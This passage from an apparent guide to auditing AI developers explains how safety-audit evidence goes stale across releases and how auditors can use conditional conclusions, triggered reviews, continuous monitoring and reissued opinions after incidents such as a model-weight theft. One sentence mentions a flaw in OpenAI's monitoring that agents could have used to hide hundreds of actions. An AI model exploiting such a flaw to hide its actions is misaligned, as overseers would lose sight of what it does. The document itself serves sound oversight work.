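| H. Staff reporting channels | December | None | Still counts | Nothing |

The number of releases is only a rough guide to how long an opinion holds. Two releases made little difference to the evidence on logging, because the auditors sent another 200 test requests in December and found the same fault. The classifier results could have gone out of date without any release, since attackers had nine months to find new techniques.

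Favourable evidence also goes out of date more easily than unfavourable evidence. Classifiers that worked in March may fail on a new model, but releasing that model does not repair a logging system. The findings in units A, C and D should therefore stand until the auditors have seen the repairs work. Otherwise, a company could escape a bad rating by releasing a new model.

One sentence in the specimen opinion is too broad because the evidence on unit B has lapsed. "The classifiers worked" should read "The classifiers passed our tests in March, before three later releases." The overall rating stays unsatisfactory because the December tests still showed the logging fault. A favourable opinion would have been much harder to defend, since the auditors had no evidence on the classifiers for the last nine months of the year.

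### Why governance evidence usually lasts longer

Gomez and colleagues rate the loss of assurance over time as high for model audits, medium for system audits and low for governance audits. Engineers change logging and access controls less often than attackers change their techniques, and companies seldom change who has the authority to approve a release.

Rapid growth can make governance evidence go out of date sooner. Gomez and colleagues note that Anthropic had doubled its workforce to 1,300 by 2025, and that new teams and departments can depart from established procedures long before the next audit. A faster release schedule could have a similar effect. Anthropic launched models on September 1, 22 and 28 and October 7, 2026. Auditors who had watched a committee examine one release carefully in the spring would not know whether it could give the same attention to four releases in about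 five weeks.

Evidence about decisions can also go out of date when the technical evidence behind them does. If the evaluations no longer suit the newest models, the example developer's managers could follow the procedure that passed the September audit and still approve a dangerous model in November.

Evidence can go out of date even when nothing inside the company changes. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that humans were still closely directing cyberattacks that used its model. By November, it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign carried out mostly by AI. An incident plan designed for attackers working at human speed might have become inadequate between those dates.

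### Conditions that end a conclusion

Brundage and colleagues want each audit conclusion to state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the model. If any of these conditions changed materially, the conclusion would be automatically downgraded or flagged for review. Under a similar rule in aviation, an organisation that changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements has to apply to amend its certificate.

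The example developer's auditors could have attached this condition to unit B:

> This conclusion covers the classifiers and models in use in March 2026. It lapses if the company loosens a blocking threshold, offers its models through a new service or releases a model that scores higher on the cyber evaluation.

The condition applies only to the unit, not to the whole opinion. The classifiers may fail on a new model, but a new model is no reason to doubt the audit of staff reporting channels. If the overall opinion lapsed with every launch, it would last 29 days on average at Anthropic's pace, and readers would soon ignore the withdrawals.

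Deciding which changes are material is harder. Financial auditors have thresholds for this, but Brundage and colleagues concede that nobody has agreed on how large a change in an AI model's capabilities should trigger a new review. Managers shouldn't decide alone, because they would be tempted to call an important release minor. The auditors could instead receive every change record directly and apply a threshold that the board approved in January. They would still need to rerun a few tests occasionally, because changes like those in GPT-4.1 may not show up in a version number.

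### Updates, triggered reviews and quarterly audits

The easiest remedy is to update old evidence shortly before signing the opinion. Under Auditing Standard 2201, auditors who test a control before the end of the year decide how much more evidence they need for the remaining months. They consider the risk, the strength of the earlier evidence, the length of the gap and the chance of an important change. The December logging test was such an update. Updating the evidence for unit E could be as simple as reading the file on the November release, but for unit B it would amount to a new audit.

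Repeating a full audit after every release would take a lot of work. Gomez and colleagues allow 100 days each for cyber evaluation and classifiers, so repeating both after each of the example developer's three releases would take 600 days. With 13 releases, those two units alone would take 2,600 days, or about twelve auditors working full time for a year. Engineers would also lose time to interviews and document requests.

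A better trigger would pick out the releases that add the most risk. Anthropic already publishes a separate analysis, as part of its own risk reporting, when it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than any whose main risks it has analysed in public. It does the same within 30 days of determining that a model used inside the company could pose significantly greater risks. Auditors could use similar triggers, although Anthropic itself decides when they apply under its policy.

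Anthropic also publishes a full Risk Report every three to six months. Each report has a coverage date, no more than 30 days before publication, and describes the risks as of that date. An overall opinion could also give a coverage date and list the evidence that predates it.

After an incident or another surprise, auditors can carry out a rapid review, which Gomez and colleagues say typically takes six to eight weeks and offers only limited assurance. Even a rapid review may be too slow to keep up with releases. One that began when Fable 5.1 launched on September 1, 2026, would have finished between October 13 and 27, after Anthropic had launched three more models.

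Auditing the riskiest units every quarter would keep the evidence fresher, but Gomez and colleagues found few documented examples of this, even in high-risk industries. They would reserve quarterly audits for controls that change quickly and for cases such as a serious incident or an unexpected gain in capability. Testing more often can also lower the quality of the tests. In October 2024, Anthropic extended the interval between its own evaluations from three months to six, partly to avoid rushing its attempts to draw out a model's abilities.

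### Continuous auditing

In continuous auditing, software tests controls automatically and reports failures as they happen. The example developer's auditors could use such software to send 20 harmless requests a day from business accounts and check that each one appears in the logs. If records went missing at random at the rate the auditors found in May, the chance of all 20 appearing would be less than one in ten million. With this check in place, the auditors would have discovered the February fault within a day instead of three months later.

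Gomez and colleagues expect this to reduce the burden on staff, because software can collect evidence without repeated requests for documents. But the company has to build and maintain the software, protect the sensitive data it gathers and find auditors who understand it. Gomez and colleagues call this approach the least mature option and report no results from an AI developer that has used it, so its benefits for safety audits are still largely a prediction.

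Facchini's repeated tests give some idea of what continuous auditing might produce. Five weeks after the September 2026 tests, Facchini reran them on five of the same models and on the replacement for a sixth. Three of the five showed no clear change. Claude Fable 5.1's preference for founders from elite universities rose clearly, from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations. GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 0.34 to 0.17, but Facchini attributed the fall to instability because the preference had already moved from 0.27 to 0.42 between the two halves of the September run. With an automatic alarm for every difference, auditors would have investigated random variation.

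The audit software can also fail. Gomez and colleagues warn of an "infinite regress", in which somebody has to audit the audit tools, then the tools used to audit those, and so on. The concern is realistic, since outside researchers found a flaw in OpenAI's monitoring that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions.

Auditors can stop the regress with a test simple enough to check by hand. Once a month, one of them could delete a few records from the copy of the logs that the software reads. If no alarm follows, the software is broken. They should also change the test accounts regularly, in case an engineer exempts those accounts from the fault. These checks would show that the software catches known failures, but it could still miss kinds of failure that nobody thought to test for.

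### Events after the year ends

Financial auditors have rules for handling what they learn after the period they audited. Under the IAASB's International Standard on Auditing 560, they must look for relevant events between the end of the year and the date of their report. After that date, they no longer have to look, but if they learn of a fact that might have changed the report, they must discuss it with management and, where appropriate, the board. If management corrects the accounts, the auditors issue a new report explaining why. If management doesn't make a necessary correction, the auditors try to stop people from relying on the old report.

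Accountants also separate events that reveal an existing problem from events that create a new one. If a customer goes bankrupt in January, the customer's debt was usually already doubtful in December, so the company corrects its year-end accounts. A warehouse fire in January doesn't change what the stock was worth in December, but the company may need to disclose it.

If a final engagement report contains a significant error or omission, Standard 11.4 of the Global Internal Audit Standards requires the chief audit executive to promptly send corrected information to everyone who received the original. An overall opinion should meet at least the same standard, because more people are likely to rely on it.

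For the example developer, the auditors should first ask for a list of releases, incidents and framework changes between December 31 and January 20. After signing, they should continue to receive reports of serious incidents. Companies can take months to discover a failure, and Anthropic found an April 2026 incident only in July. An auditor who signed an opinion in early July on the first half of that year would have had to reconsider it by the end of the month.

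### An incident found one month after signing

On February 20, 2027, the example developer's security staff discover that an outsider copied the weights of the August model in October 2026. The auditors had rated model-weight security satisfactory and concluded that the risk of theft by outsiders was within the board's limit.

The chief audit executive tells the board the same day that nobody should rely on that conclusion, even if the company can't yet explain the theft. Other recipients also need to know, but the company may reasonably delay a public notice for a few days if the notice would alert an intruder who still has access.

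The auditors then find out when the weakness arose, because that determines what they have to correct.

| When the weakness arose | Effect on the opinion for 2026 | What the auditors do |
|---|---|---|
| Before the accounting firm's tests ended in May | The satisfactory rating was wrong from the start | Correct it and recheck any other work by the firm that they relied on |
| In August, when staff set up storage for the new model | The earlier tests may have been sound, but the weights were exposed for the rest of the year | Correct the rating for the year |

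If the theft had happened in 2027 through a weakness that arose that year, the rating for 2026 could stand, but the auditors would still have to warn readers that the rating no longer described the company. If the weakness had arisen and the theft had happened before January 20, the auditors should also reissue the opinion with a note about the theft, because they would have included one if they had known.

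Suppose the weakness arose in August. The auditors had disclosed that nobody tested the controls over model weights after July, so readers had some warning, but a satisfactory rating for the whole of 2026 is still wrong. The chief audit executive reissues the opinion with this notice:

> This opinion replaces the one we signed on January 20, 2027. In February, the company discovered that an outsider had copied the weights of one model in October 2026 through a weakness that arose in August. We now rate model-weight security unsatisfactory for 2026 and conclude that the risk of theft was above the board's limit. The overall rating remains unsatisfactory.

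The auditors should keep the original opinion available beside the new version so readers can see what changed. The correction is worth making even though the overall rating stays the same, because otherwise the board might spend its whole repair budget on monitoring. If the original opinion had been favourable, the chief audit executive would have had to withdraw all of it on February 20, because the theft showed that a major risk might have been above its limit.

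The theft alone doesn't prove the auditors were careless, since reasonable assurance leaves some chance of error. They should still find out whether an update would have revealed the weakness. A December check on who could reach the newest weights would probably have found it before the chief audit executive signed, though two months too late to prevent the theft.
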